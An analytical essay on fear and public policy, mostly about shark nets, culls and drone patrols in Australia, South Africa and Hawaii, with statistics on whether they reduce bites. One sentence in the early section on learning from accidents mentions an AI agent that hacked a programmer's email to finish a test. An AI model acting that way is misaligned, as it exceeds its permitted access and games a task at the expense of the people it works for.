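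Some arithmetic shows why this can be rational. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that a new reactor design is sound, in which case a serious accident has a 1 per cent chance in any decade. They see a 10 per cent chance of a hidden flaw, which would raise the risk to 20 per cent. The overall chance of an accident is therefore 2.9 per cent. If an accident then happens, even one that hurts nobody, the probability of a flaw rises to about 69 per cent, and the chance of another accident in the next decade rises to about 14 per cent, almost five times the original estimate. One more wreck on a railway with a century of accident statistics would barely change anyone's estimate.

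The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning explains why a small accident can matter more than its number of victims suggests. The weakness of the argument is that a false alarm can also do harm. Zeckhauser and Sunstein note that the presidential inquiry into Three Mile Island expected the released radiation to cause less than one case of cancer. They blame the accident for ending the construction of new American reactors for 30 years, and they think the coal and oil plants that replaced them surely harmed more people. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a narrowly avoided nuclear catastrophe, had come out the same month as the accident.

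They probably blame the accident for too much, since American utilities had been cancelling reactor orders for several years before it. The cancer estimate covers only that one leak, so it is weak evidence of how bad the next might be. Still, they have a point about proportion. An alarming signal is a good reason to inspect every similar reactor, and it is reasonable to relax if the inspectors find nothing. The signal is a much weaker reason to stop building reactors and burn coal instead.

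By this test, people learn very little from a fatal shark bite. The death at Woorim Beach was a tragedy, but it should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of the danger in Australian waters. People would learn more from a run of bites where there had been none, because something in the water might have changed. The incident in which an AI agent hacked a programmer's email to finish a test is closer to the reactor case. The direct damage was small, but engineers know far less about how such agents behave than about trains, so one incident can reasonably change their estimates a great deal.

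### Happyville and the price of confidence

Even when fear is mistaken, relieving it may be worth something. *Trouble in Happyville* (Portney, 1992) presents this idea as a puzzle. Happyville has a thousand adults and a natural contaminant in its drinking water. Every resident believes the contaminant may be causing the town's above-average cancer rate and is willing to pay 1,000 dollars a year to remove it. The town's director of environmental protection has asked the ten best risk assessors in the world, several of whom work for an anti-cancer campaign group. All ten would stake their reputations on the substance being harmless. The director has explained this repeatedly and well, but the residents distrust officials and remain frightened.

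Portney asks how much people would benefit each year from removing the contaminant. An economist who measures benefits by what people will pay would answer a million dollars, while someone who counts cancers prevented would answer zero. Choosing a figure in between means treating fear as a real harm, though a smaller one than cancer.

Portney then changes the story so that a company put the contaminant there, a careful survey produced the 1,000-dollar figure, and someone has sued. Should the company pay a million dollars a year in damages for a substance that ten experts consider harmless? Portney didn't answer this question or the earlier one, and asked readers to send him their answers. Many people who are happy to let Happyville spend its own money on peace of mind will hesitate to make somebody else pay for it. The same concern applies to shark nets, because taxpayers who never swim help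 to pay for swimmers' peace of mind, and turtles drown in the nets.

An official who ignores the town's beliefs may still have a reason to clean the water. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, found that even a paternalistic director, who judges the town's welfare by the director's own beliefs, might invest, because frightened citizens act on their fear. Suppose that each resident spends 600 dollars a year on bottled water, and that treating the supply would cost 400 dollars a head. The treatment prevents no cancer but leaves everyone 200 dollars better off. (Free and convincing information would be better still, but Portney's director has already tried that.)

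Zeckhauser and Sunstein, though critics of overreaction, also count reassurance as a benefit. In their example, squad cars probably catch more criminals than mounted police, but the sound of hooves at night does more to calm people. If a fear persists after the facts have been explained, they suggest that officials look for something almost like a placebo that is cheap, highly visible and apparently effective. They also warn that reducing fear should not override every other consideration, and that some precautions make fear worse, as when a police officer posted at a college door to prevent shootings reminds every student of them.

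In June 2026 a shark critically injured a woman swimming in the patrolled area at Coogee Beach in Sydney. Two weeks later New South Wales announced that it would expand daily drone patrols from 26 Sydney beaches to 38. The premier, Chris Minns, said that the measures aimed both to reduce risk and to give swimmers some confidence (The Straits Times, *Shark attacks prompt daily drone monitoring of Sydney beaches*, 2026). Drones seem to have reassured some surfers. The president of a surf club on the state's north coast told News Of The Area (2026) that they were "giving us more confidence regarding safety".

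But drones meant to reassure swimmers will also spot sharks. According to Xinhua's *Australia's NSW boosts shark surveillance after Sydney beach attack* (2026), Minns warned that more patrols would probably produce more reported sightings even if there were no more sharks than before. A local member of parliament, Jacqui Scruby, welcomed the drones and asked for enough openness about the programme "to reduce risk without destroying confidence". It is unclear whether swimmers will end up calmer. To value the programme as Happyville's director might, the state would have to ask what swimmers would pay for the patrols once they knew how rare bites are.

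Politicians also defend shark control as protection for tourism, which is easier to measure than dread. KPMG's *Shark Control Program Evaluation Report* (2024), written for the Queensland government, lists tourism among the reasons the state needs its programme. But it found few empirical studies of whether bites drive tourists away, especially in Australia. Its one worked example is a bite at New Smyrna Beach in Florida. Hotels in the county gained 424 nights of bookings as journalists and curious people arrived, while surrounding counties lost 550 nights, and another 415 were lost over the next 30 days. The net loss was 541 nights, or about 108,000 dollars at 200 dollars a night, which would not pay for much shark control.

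A cluster of bites might do more damage to tourism. After several attacks in the Whitsunday islands, the head of the local tourism body said in 2019 that the attacks had partly caused a fall in visitors. But Sea Shepherd's *Evidence disputes claims that shark encounters cause harm to New South Wales* (2015) cites at least 13 occasions since 2009 when beach attendance or tourism rose after an encounter. Both organisations have an interest in the answer, and neither claim separates the effect of sharks from that of weather, prices or school holidays. Some tourists who avoid one beach also go to another instead, so a resort's loss may be no loss to the state. Reassurance is still a real benefit of shark control, but the tourism argument adds little to it without better numbers.

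### Laws that calm deliberation does not pass

Fear can also be useful to people who do not share it. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that a new law needs three things that usually develop separately: a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood. He called the occasional moments when they come together policy windows. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied "focusing events", the disasters that open such windows. They are sudden and rare, they do harm or suggest greater harm to come, and the public learns of them at about the same time as officials do. The US Congress had argued for years about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

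Sunstein notes that the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake, then declines steadily as memories fade. The earthquake risk does not fall to match, so people who have become calmer are not necessarily wiser. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he writes that the availability heuristic can be "the solution, not the problem", because people protect themselves when they remember things going wrong. Zeckhauser and Sunstein make the same point about drunk driving. They calculate that a driver who has been drinking has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash on any trip, and predict that an advertisement with that figure would do less good than a picture of a car wrapped around a tree.

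Frightened legislators can also pass bad laws. In the summer of 2001, vivid coverage of shark attacks in the United States led to new legislation in Florida, although, according to Zeckhauser and Sunstein, there was no reliable evidence that attacks had increased. Kingdon's theory suggests that preparing proposals in advance is a partial remedy, because politicians reach for existing proposals when a policy window opens, and the quality of the law depends heavily on what is ready. After a fatal bite, a fisheries department can offer drones if it has already tested them, but will offer nets if it has nothing else.

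Fear of one AI danger might likewise help with another. It may increase the total attention paid to AI, which the diversion argument assumes is fixed. A government alarmed about rogue agents might hire engineers and require companies to report incidents, and the same engineers could then examine a credit-scoring system. Arvind Narayanan, a critic of superintelligence policy, has said publicly that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks that since President Biden's 2023 executive order, AI ethics and AI safety campaigners have often benefited from each other's efforts, though they are generally unwilling to work together. In public opinion experiments, headlines about catastrophe did not reduce concern about present harms, which supports his view.

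Those experiments did not test whether worry about present harms reduces worry about catastrophe, and measures against catastrophe may help with present harms more than the reverse. A halt to building more powerful models would also delay some new kinds of fraud, but a rule against biased credit scores would do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. Some people in the catastrophe camp think that quarrels over AI ethics made the word "safety" suspect to the Trump administration, and that officials therefore stopped listening to warnings about extinction. That harm to the warners' reputation is serious for them, but it is different from people having room for only one worry.

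### When dread is a bad guide

False reassurance does harm when it leads people to take more risks. Brianna Le Busque of the University of South Australia, quoted in AusSMC's *How do we manage shark encounters on Australian beaches?*, warns that nets can give swimmers "false security". Chicago Booth's *Why Trump Is Deregulating in the Wrong Way* describes a similar effect in a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, in which car safety rules reduced deaths much less than expected because drivers adjusted their behaviour. If a net cut the risk of each hour in the water by 20 per cent and swimmers responded by staying in 30 per cent longer, bites would rise by 4 per cent. Swimmers who understood the odds might gladly accept that in return for more swimming, but those who thought the net kept every shark out would not have agreed to it. Le Busque's warning is an expert opinion, and measuring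 the effect would require knowing how long people swim at netted and unnetted beaches. The New South Wales government at least avoided the worst version of the problem by stating, in *Major boost to shark-spotting drones to improve beach safety*, that no government can promise there will never be another incident.

Slovic's defence also assumes that the public's fears are its own. Sunstein warns that political actors, for selfish or public-spirited reasons, can exploit probability neglect to win attention for problems that may not deserve it. After the Coogee attack, the former Australian prime minister Tony Abbott called for a cull, and the state's agriculture minister confirmed that everything was "on the table", according to *‘Kill them’* (2026), from the Sydney talk-radio station 2GB. Abbott may be sincere, and a frightened public might have demanded a cull without him. A useful check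 is whether the proposed measure fits the event that caused the fear. The suspected attacker at Coogee was a great white, which the law protects from culling. Minns said he would not rule out a cull of bull sharks, which lack that protection but probably were not involved in the attack.

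## What led governments to net and cull sharks

New South Wales, Durban and Queensland all began catching sharks to protect swimmers long before *Jaws* came out in 1975, so the film could not have created the fear that led to these programmes, although the usual explanation says it did. Shark bites preceded all three programmes, but the governments also wanted to protect tourism, and the later two had an existing programme to copy. It is therefore hard to say how much fear influenced their decisions.

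### Sydney, Durban and Queensland

Surf Life Saving Australia (2018) lists no shark attacks on Sydney or Newcastle beaches between 1929 and 1932. In 1934, sharks attacked people at Queenscliff in January, Dee Why in March and North Steyne in April, on a stretch of Sydney's coast where attacks had been rare. By June, a committee of surf lifesavers had recommended netting the city's beaches without delay. In March 1935 the state cabinet agreed to subsidise the work, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Protecting Bathers* (1935).

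Two more years passed without a net. The Opunake Times' *Shark Menace* (1937) reports that cost was still holding the government back that July. Netting seemed too expensive unless a factory bought the catch, and ministers did not want to set one up. Adrian Curlewis, who had chaired the state's advisory committee, complained that the attacks had shocked the public but that feeling had "again died down". He thought it would be tragic if it took another attack to rouse people, especially while the world was watching Australia's 150th anniversary celebrations. The nets went in later that year.

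This history does not fit an availability cascade well. Alarm put nets on the agenda and led the cabinet to a decision within about a year. But the alarm had faded by the time the boats went out, and the man pushing hardest for nets worried that people were not frightened enough.

Durban had a worse run. Sharks attacked 21 people there between 1943 and 1951 and killed seven, according to the KwaZulu-Natal Sharks Board's *History of protection against shark attack in KZN*. The city copied Sydney and laid nets along its beachfront in 1952. (The Sharks Board, which now runs the nets, counts seven of them. Dudley and Gribble, in *Management of Shark Control Programmes*, count twelve.)

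Those nets did not protect the resorts to the south. Sharks killed five people there in 107 days between December 1957, which locals still call Black December, and Easter 1958. Holidaymakers fled, and several towns, fearing financial disaster, built enclosures out of poles, wire and netting, which the waves soon wrecked. A navy frigate dropped depth charges, which killed eight sharks and probably attracted more to feed on the dead fish. The depth charges, more than anything else in the history of shark control, could be called panic. The larger resorts installed nets in 1962, four years later.

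Queensland started in September of the same year, after several deaths, using nets and baited drumlines on the Gold Coast and Sunshine Coast and at Cairns. At first the state paid contractors a bounty for every shark longer than two metres. Its fisheries department later told a national inquiry that regular attacks had made popular beaches "unsafe for recreation", according to the Parliament of Australia's *Evidence received about the need for, and effectiveness of, lethal shark control*.

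Money was a motive throughout. Dudley and Gribble say that the Natal nets were a response to the harm that attacks had done to local tourism, and that tourism was the economic justification in Queensland too. Cliff and Dudley (2011), in *Reducing the environmental impact of shark-control programs*, quote a writer of the 1960s who thought the cost of Durban's nets small compared with the benefit to the city and its visitors. All three researchers worked for bodies with a stake in the programmes, so this is close to an official account of the motives, but it is plausible. A council that nets a beach to save its hotels need not be afraid of sharks itself, because it is reacting to its customers' fear. In Natal that fear had already emptied the resorts, which is better evidence of an economic loss than KPMG found in modern Australia, although the Sharks Board gives no figure for the loss.

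Other stories might have influenced governments where *Jaws* could not. In a newsreel held by the online archive Australian Screen, the narrator talks about a "man-eating monster" and "the marauder", but the film dates from 1939, two years after the Sydney nets. In the 1950s the Australian surgeon Victor Coppleson popularised the idea of a rogue shark, an individual that acquires a taste for human flesh, early enough to have influenced Queensland and the Natal resorts. However, nets and drumlines are an odd way to hunt a rogue, since they catch any large shark that comes along.

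### Western Australia, 2011 to 2014

Fiction could more plausibly have influenced policy in Western Australia, because the government there started killing sharks decades after the film. Sharks killed six people in the state in the twenty years to 2009, then five between 4 September 2011 and the middle of July 2012, including two in October 2011.

In 2012 Western Australia adopted what it called an "imminent threat" policy. It let officials set baited drumlines after a bite, and kill a shark swimming near a popular beach before it had bitten anybody. After 16 months without a death, a shark killed a surfer named Chris Boyd on 23 November 2013. Less than three weeks later the premier, Colin Barnett, announced a plan to hook large sharks off the busiest beaches all summer (*Western Australia implements shark 'bait and kill' zones*, 2013).

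People who concluded from the six deaths that the danger had risen were not simply confusing vividness with frequency, because bites had in fact become more frequent. If deaths had continued at random at the old rate, the chance of five or more in the 27 months after the September 2011 death would have been roughly 1 in 1,600. That figure exaggerates how surprising the cluster was, because people would have noticed one on any of many coasts and in any of many years. More people may also have been in the water.

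The trial began on 25 January 2014. According to SharkSmart's *2014 Lethal Drumline Trial*, the state's account, contractors placed up to 30 drumlines off Perth and up to 30 more in the south-west, about a kilometre from shore. They had orders to kill any white, tiger or bull shark of three metres or more and to release other animals that were healthy enough to survive.

By 30 April the hooks had caught 172 sharks. *Off the hook* (Padula, 2015), a teaching case for public servants, reports that the vast majority were tiger sharks, one was a bull shark, and none was a great white. The state's own review blamed great whites for most fatal bites in Western Australia. Crews killed 50 large tiger sharks. Fourteen smaller sharks died on the lines, and crews killed four more that were too weak to release, according to X-Ray Mag's *Western Australia Shark Cull Rejected*. The trial cost 1.28 million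 Australian dollars, or about 25,600 for each large shark killed.

The government called this a success and asked for three more years. When members of the state parliament pressed the fisheries minister, Ken Baston, on whether the lines had reduced the risk, he said that there had been no deaths during the trial, but that "you cannot measure" whether there would have been any without it. He said the government had acted because, after seven deaths in three years (he was counting one from 2010), it thought it "needed to do something more than what it was already doing". Queensland had used drumlines since 1962, so he considered them "the obvious next step".

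Baston's answer is the most revealing evidence about motive in the episode. Politicians often give tidy reasons after the event, but his was not especially flattering. He described a government that felt it had to act and chose the most readily available measure that looked tested. This is roughly how John Kingdon thought laws get made when a policy window opens.

Many Western Australians opposed the cull. Thousands came to two rallies at Cottesloe Beach, activists took bait off the hooks, and the premier's department received 286,000 emails and letters about sharks, many of them form letters. More than 100 scientists had already signed a petition against a cull.

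The extension would have put up to 72 drumlines in the water each summer until 2017, and it needed a public environmental review. In September 2014 the state's Environmental Protection Authority advised against it, citing "a high degree of scientific uncertainty" about the effect on the south-western population of great whites, a species the trial had not caught. The government withdrew the proposal in October.

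The imminent-threat policy remained in force. That same month a shark, or possibly two, bit off surfer Sean Pollard's arm and his other hand near Esperance. Officials set drumlines and killed two great whites, one of which carried a tag for the state's own tracking research. Christopher Neff, a political scientist at the University of Sydney, pointed out in The Conversation's *Response to the latest shark bite is fuelled by myth and retribution* that nobody could say whether either animal had bitten Pollard, who thought his attackers were bronze whalers, a different species.

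### What the newspapers printed

Sabatier and Huveneers (2018), in *Changes in Media Portrayal of Human-wildlife Conflict During Successive Fatal Shark Bites*, followed Western Australian newspapers through the six deaths. They searched the 16 papers that sold more than 30,000 copies an issue, found 845 articles about sharks, and drew 361 of them at random to code by topic, tone and the people quoted. They also divided the whole count by the number of days in each period:

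| Period | Days | Shark articles per day |
|---|---|---|
| Six months before the first death | 185 | 0.16 |
| First to second death | 36 | 1.11 |
| Second to third death | 12 | 1.75 |
| Third to fourth death | 161 | 1.07 |
| Fourth to fifth death | 105 | 0.74 |
| Three months after the fifth death | 93 | 1.64 |
| Six months before the sixth death | 185 | 0.62 |
| Three months after the sixth death | 92 | 2.26 |

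The period in the second-last row begins most of a year after the previous death, yet newspapers were still running about four times as many shark stories as they had before the cluster. Before the first death, articles about the harm sharks do were about as common as neutral ones and ones about the good they do. Afterwards about 70 per cent focused on harm, and the share stayed near that level until after Boyd's death. Conservation groups went from the second most quoted source to the least quoted. Scientists rarely appeared in stories about bites.

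Sabatier and Huveneers think this coverage kept people believing that fatal bites were likely, and that it "most likely contributed" to the government's response to the sixth death. They may be right, but they cannot establish this by coding newspapers, because they did not measure what readers believed or what ministers read. The deaths could have caused both the coverage and the policy. Some of the coverage also followed the policy. The peak in the last row falls in the months when the state announced and launched the drumlines. More than 70 per cent of the articles in that period were about measures against sharks, and many of them criticised the cull.

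### The "Jaws effect"

Neff (who now publishes as Chris Pepin-Neff) made the best-known argument that fiction shaped shark policy in a 2014 paper on Western Australia. Neff argued that politicians explain real bites using the plot of *Jaws*, and called this the Jaws effect. The paper found three themes in the government's public statements and policy documents: sharks hunt people on purpose, bites are fatal, and killing individual sharks solves the problem. Barnett, for instance, spoke repeatedly of "rogue sharks". Pepin-Neff gives a later example in Scientific American's *The Applause for Jaws despite Flaws*. In 2024 a district council in South Australia voted to let fisheries officers kill great whites after a bite, arguing that sharks are "capable of learned behaviour" and the same shark might bite again.

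In an essay for a marine science blog, Neff gives three reasons why a politician would want to use the film. Scientists need months to work out what happened, but a grieving town wants an explanation at once. Scientists may also conclude that nobody was at fault, which leaves the government open to blame, whereas a rogue shark is a clear culprit. And because bites are so rare, killing a shark will nearly always appear to work, since the next bite might not have come for years anyway.

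Neff's essay explains well how politicians justify killing sharks, but it does not show that they would have chosen otherwise without *Jaws*. The record before 1975 suggests they might well have made the same choice. Neff does not quite claim more than this, since the essay describes politicians using *Jaws* to keep control of a decision, which implies that they already had one in mind.

The Jaws explanation also fits the imminent-threat policy much better than the 2014 trial. Setting hooks where somebody has just been bitten, to try to catch the animal responsible, is close to the plot of the film. The trial put hooks off busy beaches for a whole summer and killed whatever large shark took the bait, whether or not anyone had been bitten nearby. Officials modelled the trial on Queensland's programme. According to SharkSmart, they designed the proposed extension after studying the long-running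 programmes there and in New South Wales, South Africa and Brazil.

*Jaws* might still have mattered by weakening public resistance to measures against sharks, as Pepin-Neff thinks it did. That is hard to reconcile with the rallies at Cottesloe, since Pepin-Neff's own essay describes the protests against shark culling as the largest in history. Benchley, who wrote the novel, also rejected the rogue-shark theory. After a fatal bite in Western Australia in 2000, he told Australians in an open letter that "such creatures do not exist".

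### Did shark bites cost a president votes?

A premier can think that another bite is very unlikely and still expect voters to punish the government if one happens. Culling sharks would then make political sense, whether or not it protected swimmers. Political scientists have argued for two decades about whether voters behave this way, and most of the argument concerns shark attacks during one American summer.

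In July 1916 sharks killed four people in New Jersey, two of them in a creek some way from the open sea. Local men threw dynamite into the creek, and President Woodrow Wilson's cabinet promised federal help to drive the sharks away, as National Geographic's *2 weeks, 4 deaths, and the start of America's fear of sharks* (2015) recounts. Wilson was up for re-election that November.

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels compared Woodrow Wilson's 1916 results across New Jersey's counties, allowing for how each had voted in 1912. He did about 3 percentage points worse than expected in the four counties that depended on beach tourism. In some beach towns the drop was about 13 points, according to IFLScience's *Did deadly shark attacks influence the 1916 presidential election?* Achen and Bartels concluded that voters punish leaders for misfortunes no government controls.

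Fowler and Hall (2017), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, disputed Achen and Bartels's finding that shark attacks in New Jersey lost the president votes. Using all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012, they estimated that an attack lowers the vote share of the president's party in that county by about half a percentage point, which they could not distinguish from zero. They also reran the New Jersey analysis in 396 versions, varying judgement calls such as whether to leave out Essex County and which counties to count as beach counties. In about three quarters of these versions, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

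The result for the towns held up less well. Achen and Bartels had dropped one beach town, Sea Side Park, because they mistakenly believed it had split in two. Putting it back cut the estimated loss from 12.8 points to 5.6. When Fowler and Hall included towns in all four beach counties, the estimated loss disappeared.

Their last test is the most damaging. They took 593 cases in which a coastal state voted in a presidential election with no recent fatal shark attack, and compared coastal counties with inland ones in the same way. A sound method would produce a statistically significant "shark effect" in about 5 per cent of these cases by chance. This one produced it in 27 per cent.

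Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that they had never claimed shark attacks sway elections in general. They argued that in 1916 three quarters of the rooms in the shore resorts stood empty in high season and people explicitly blamed Wilson, neither of which happens after a typical attack. They had left out Essex because its Democratic boss had worked against Wilson in 1912, which made that year a misleading baseline there. They also said that Fowler and Hall had misunderstood how the shore towns ran their elections, and that correcting the mistake restored the effect. They found it unsurprising that the test of 593 cases kept turning up differences because, they said, everyone knows the Texas coast votes differently from inland Texas.

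The point about Essex is fair, but the one about Texas seems to help their critics. If coastal counties often swing differently from inland ones for reasons unrelated to sharks, then a 3-point swing in one coastal state in one year is weak evidence that sharks caused it. *Beaches or Boarding?* (*American Politics Research*, 2026) examines the New Jersey case. Sharks may have affected the vote there in 1916, but there is little sign of a general rule.

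Voters might blame a state premier's government for shark attacks more readily than they would blame a president, because presidents do not run beaches. Neither pair of researchers tested that. Politicians may also act to avoid a punishment that voters would never impose.

### The same film, a different policy

The shark scientist Colin Simpfendorfer told the Australian Senate's inquiry that American governments essentially do not try to catch sharks or reduce their numbers, because they treat meeting one as "an assumed risk". They take this approach even though Americans saw *Jaws* first and sharks bite many of them. Hawaii used to cull sharks but stopped.

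Cape Cod, in Massachusetts, did not put out hooks after a shark killed a man at Wellfleet in 2018, despite public fear, a politician's demands for a cull and at least some loss of trade. Ron Beaty, a county commissioner, had been ridiculed before the death for proposing a pre-emptive attack on the sharks and the seals they eat. Afterwards he looked prescient, and he warned that if another person died, "especially if it's a child", then "politics be damned". By the next summer officials were closing beaches almost daily because of shark sightings, according to the New Statesman (2019). Beach attendance that June was 10 per cent lower than the year before.

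Part of the explanation may be that American bites are less often fatal than Australian ones. The Cape had one death, while Western Australia had six. But the two countries also give governments different responsibilities. Barnett told the Senate inquiry that his government had a "duty of care" to reduce the risk of attack, and New South Wales ministers talk in similar terms. Daryl McPhee, an Australian academic who gave evidence to the same inquiry, found this strange. He said a rock climber does not expect the government to make the cliff completely safe. Once a state has accepted responsibility for sharks, and has contractors and a budget for catching them, people ask after every new bite whether it is doing enough.

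Two countries differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove that. Western Australia offers a closer comparison, because the state, the premier and the sharks stayed the same while the procedure changed. The three-month trial went ahead quickly under exemptions from the laws that protect great whites. The three-year extension had to pass a public review by a regulator whose job was to consider the effects on sharks, and it failed. When Durban installed its nets in 1952, the city seems to have given no thought to their ecological consequences, according to Dudley and Gribble.

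In December 2014, two months after the withdrawal, a great white killed a teenage spearfisher near Albany. There is no reason to think people found this death less horrible than Boyd's, but the government did not bring back the summer drumlines. The regulator's advice probably influenced that decision a great deal, and presumably so did the memory of the crowds at Cottesloe, who had strong feelings against the cull.

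## Whether nets and culls reduced shark bites

Ken Baston, the fisheries minister behind Western Australia's 2014 drumline trial, said that nobody could measure whether it had prevented a death. He was right, because the trial was too short. Sharks had killed seven people in the state in about three years, which is an average of 0.6 deaths in a little over three months, the length of the trial. Even if the hooks did nothing, there was about a 55 per cent chance that nobody would be killed during the trial.

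Other governments have kept gear in the water for 18, 60 or almost 90 years, long enough for a large effect to appear. The complaint that fear led governments to choose a useless measure depends partly on whether one did, because a frightened government can still choose a measure that works.

### Hawaii's six culls

On 13 December 1958 a shark bit off William Weaver's leg off Lanikai, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, and he died. Hawaii began killing sharks the next year under the Billy Weaver Shark Research and Control Program. Between 1959 and 1976 the state spent over $300,000 and killed 4,668 sharks in six campaigns, partly to calm public fears. Wetherbee, Lowe and Crow (1994) reviewed all six in *A Review of Shark Control in Hawaii with Recommendations for Future Research* and found no measurable effect on the rate of attacks.

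They also put the average cost at 182 dollars a shark, which does not fit their other figures. Dividing 300,000 dollars by 4,668 sharks gives about 64 dollars. The higher figure could come from averaging the six programmes' separate costs, which would count a small, expensive programme as much as a large, cheap one. For example, if one programme catches 100 sharks for 30,000 dollars and another catches 2,000 for 60,000, their costs of 300 and 30 dollars a shark average 165, although the state paid only about 43 dollars a shark overall. Converting old dollars into later prices would also raise the figure. Both explanations are guesses, and the total spending supports only the 64-dollar figure.

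Hawaii's culls may have had little effect on tiger sharks, which cause most attacks there. The University of Hawaii counts only 554 tiger sharks among the 4,668 sharks killed, or 12 per cent. The planners believed that each tiger shark kept to a short stretch of coast, so killing the local ones would make a beach safe. Nobody had tested that belief, and biologists now know that large sharks travel widely. A researcher who had worked with the leader of the Weaver programme wrote in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that nobody had conclusively shown that the culls reduced shark populations at all. If they didn't, Hawaii is a poor test of what happens when a government does reduce shark numbers.

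The count of attacks has problems too. Balazs, in *Annotated List of Shark Attacks in the Hawaiian Islands, 1779-1993*, describes 104 cases one by one, leaving out those in which a shark bit only a surfboard. Sorting them by date gives this picture:

| Period | Cases | Deaths among them | Cases per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 to 1958, before the culls | 20 | 8 | 1.1 |
| 1959 to 1976, during the culls | 17 | 6 | 0.9 |
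| 1977 to June 1993, after the culls | 44 | 17 | 2.7 |

The drop from 20 cases to 17 could easily be due to chance. The rate nearly tripled after the culls stopped, perhaps because they had been working, but perhaps because surfing and tourism were growing or because more cases were being recorded. Balazs found old cases by searching archives, whereas from 1981 newspapers and television reported nearly every new one as it happened. Without a record of how many people were in the water, nobody can separate these explanations.

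Humane Society International Australia, which opposes culling, gives a simpler account of the Hawaiian result, with 0.6 attacks a year both during the programmes and afterwards. Balazs lists 11 non-fatal cases between 1959 and 1976, or 0.6 a year, so the figure appears to leave out the six deaths. There can be good reasons to leave some out. In 1967 a man disappeared when a boat capsized between Oahu and Molokai, and his remains were found inside an 11-foot tiger shark, but he may have drowned first. Balazs thought that nine of the 44 dead on his whole list had probably drowned or died in some other way before a shark reached them, and he could not tell in another 19 cases. But in 1960 people saw a 20-foot shark attack a net fisherman who had been swept out to sea, and leaving him out is hard to defend. The rate also did not hold steady afterwards, since non-fatal cases alone ran at 1.5 a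 year in the 1980s.

### How long someone would have to count

Even with a perfect list, 18 years is a short time to study something that happens about once a year. Suppose a programme cuts a coast's average from one bite a year to one every two years. Many years will have no bites either way, so a researcher has to count for a long time to tell the two rates apart.

The usual statistical standards allow a useless programme to pass as effective (or as harmful) only 5 per cent of the time, and require a programme that really halves bites to pass the test 80 per cent of the time. Meeting both means that the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times its standard error, which measures how far the observed difference typically strays by chance. If bites occur independently, the variance of a count equals its average. After T years of counting before the programme and T years during it, the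 difference between the two yearly rates therefore has a variance of (1 + 0.5) / T. The true difference is 0.5, so:

0.5 = 2.8 × √(1.5 / T)

T = 2.8² × 1.5 / 0.5² = 7.84 × 1.5 / 0.25 ≈ 47 years

To reliably detect a halving of shark attacks, a researcher would need 47 years of records from before the programme and another 47 from after it began. Hawaii offers roughly 18 years on each side, enough to reliably detect only a cut of about three quarters or more. With that much data, a researcher would miss a halving about six times in ten.

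The time needed falls as bites become more common. A coast with ten bites a year would need less than five years on each side, while a single beach with one bite a decade would need 470. If bites cluster so that the yearly counts have twice the variance they would have if bites were independent, the 47 years become 94.

New South Wales began a six-month trial of shark nets on its north coast in December 2016. White sharks had attacked between zero and six people a year in the area. Smith (2016), in *Proving the effectiveness of shark nets in reducing attacks*, calculated that if the nets prevented three quarters of these attacks, almost every year would have one attack or none. But most years would have one or none even if the nets did nothing, so a season with few attacks would prove very little. Nor would a bite at a netted beach prove that the nets had failed.

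"No measurable effect" is a fair description of the Hawaiian culls, but they could have done nothing or could have prevented half of the attacks. Humane Society International Australia goes beyond this evidence when it concludes that culling does not reduce bites.

### The case that nets work

Supporters of nets think the effect is far larger than a halving, which should make it visible in the records. Graeme Stewart, a Sydney physician and medical researcher, makes their best case in *Shark nets do protect human life* (Pearls and Irritations, 2025). He compares deaths before and after three governments put gear in the water. The KwaZulu-Natal Sharks Board has published similar figures for the province's other beaches.

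| Place | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney ocean beaches | 9 deaths in the decade before 1937 | None at a netted beach until September 2025 |
| Durban | 7 deaths, 1943 to 1951 | None since 1952 |
| Other KwaZulu-Natal beaches | 16 deaths and 11 serious injuries, 1940 to the 1960s | No deaths and 4 serious injuries in about three decades |
| Queensland ocean beaches | 19 deaths in 36 attacks, 1916 to 1962 | 2 deaths in 63 years |

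Stewart treats these as a replicated result, because different governments, decades apart, did roughly the same thing and then saw deaths almost disappear. He does not know how the nets prevent deaths, since sharks can swim around them, but says he would prescribe a drug with such a record without waiting to learn how it worked. He calculates that the chance of Sydney's record happening by luck is less than one in a billion.

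He is right that luck cannot explain it. At nine deaths a decade, Sydney would have expected about 79 deaths in the next 88 years. That decade probably exaggerates the normal risk, because governments install nets after unusually bad years. But even if it was ten times worse than usual, Sydney would have expected about eight deaths since, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 2,700. Many things changed after 1937, though, and the calculation doesn't show which of them explain the drop in deaths.

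Gibbs, Fetterplace and colleagues (2020), in *Effects and effectiveness of lethal shark hazard management*, examined 150 years of recorded injuries in New South Wales. They agree that bites became less frequent after the nets went in. But they point out that people also changed how they used the beach, lifesavers improved their patrols, and ambulances and hospitals got much better at saving people with life-threatening bleeding. The share of bites that kill has fallen significantly in recent decades.

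The nets changed as well. In 1937 they hung off 18 Sydney beaches all year, while today they hang off 51 beaches between Newcastle and Wollongong for part of the year. The state began to standardise the netting only in 1972. A single before-and-after comparison therefore combines several different programmes.

Surfboards may account for much of the fall in deaths. According to Tucker and colleagues, almost all white shark victims were swimmers until the 1960s, and most of those swimmers died, but most victims since then have been surfers. A board makes a white shark bite much easier to survive. About 55% of bites on people in the water are fatal, compared with about 12% of bites on surfers, so the shift to surfers would reduce deaths per bite even without nets. Tucker and colleagues also count more than 30 bites at netted beaches in New South Wales, a few of them serious, and think that some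 could have been fatal farther from a good hospital. Stewart counts only deaths, so his comparison omits these bites.

Surf-beach nets do not cover Sydney's estuaries, where bull sharks killed 11 people between 1900 and 1963 and nobody in the next 55 years. Tucker and colleagues give part of the credit to warnings against swimming at dawn and dusk and to swimming enclosures, which shut sharks out, unlike surf-beach nets. Deaths can evidently stop for a long time in places without surf-beach nets, although nets along the coast may also have caught bull sharks on their way to the harbour.

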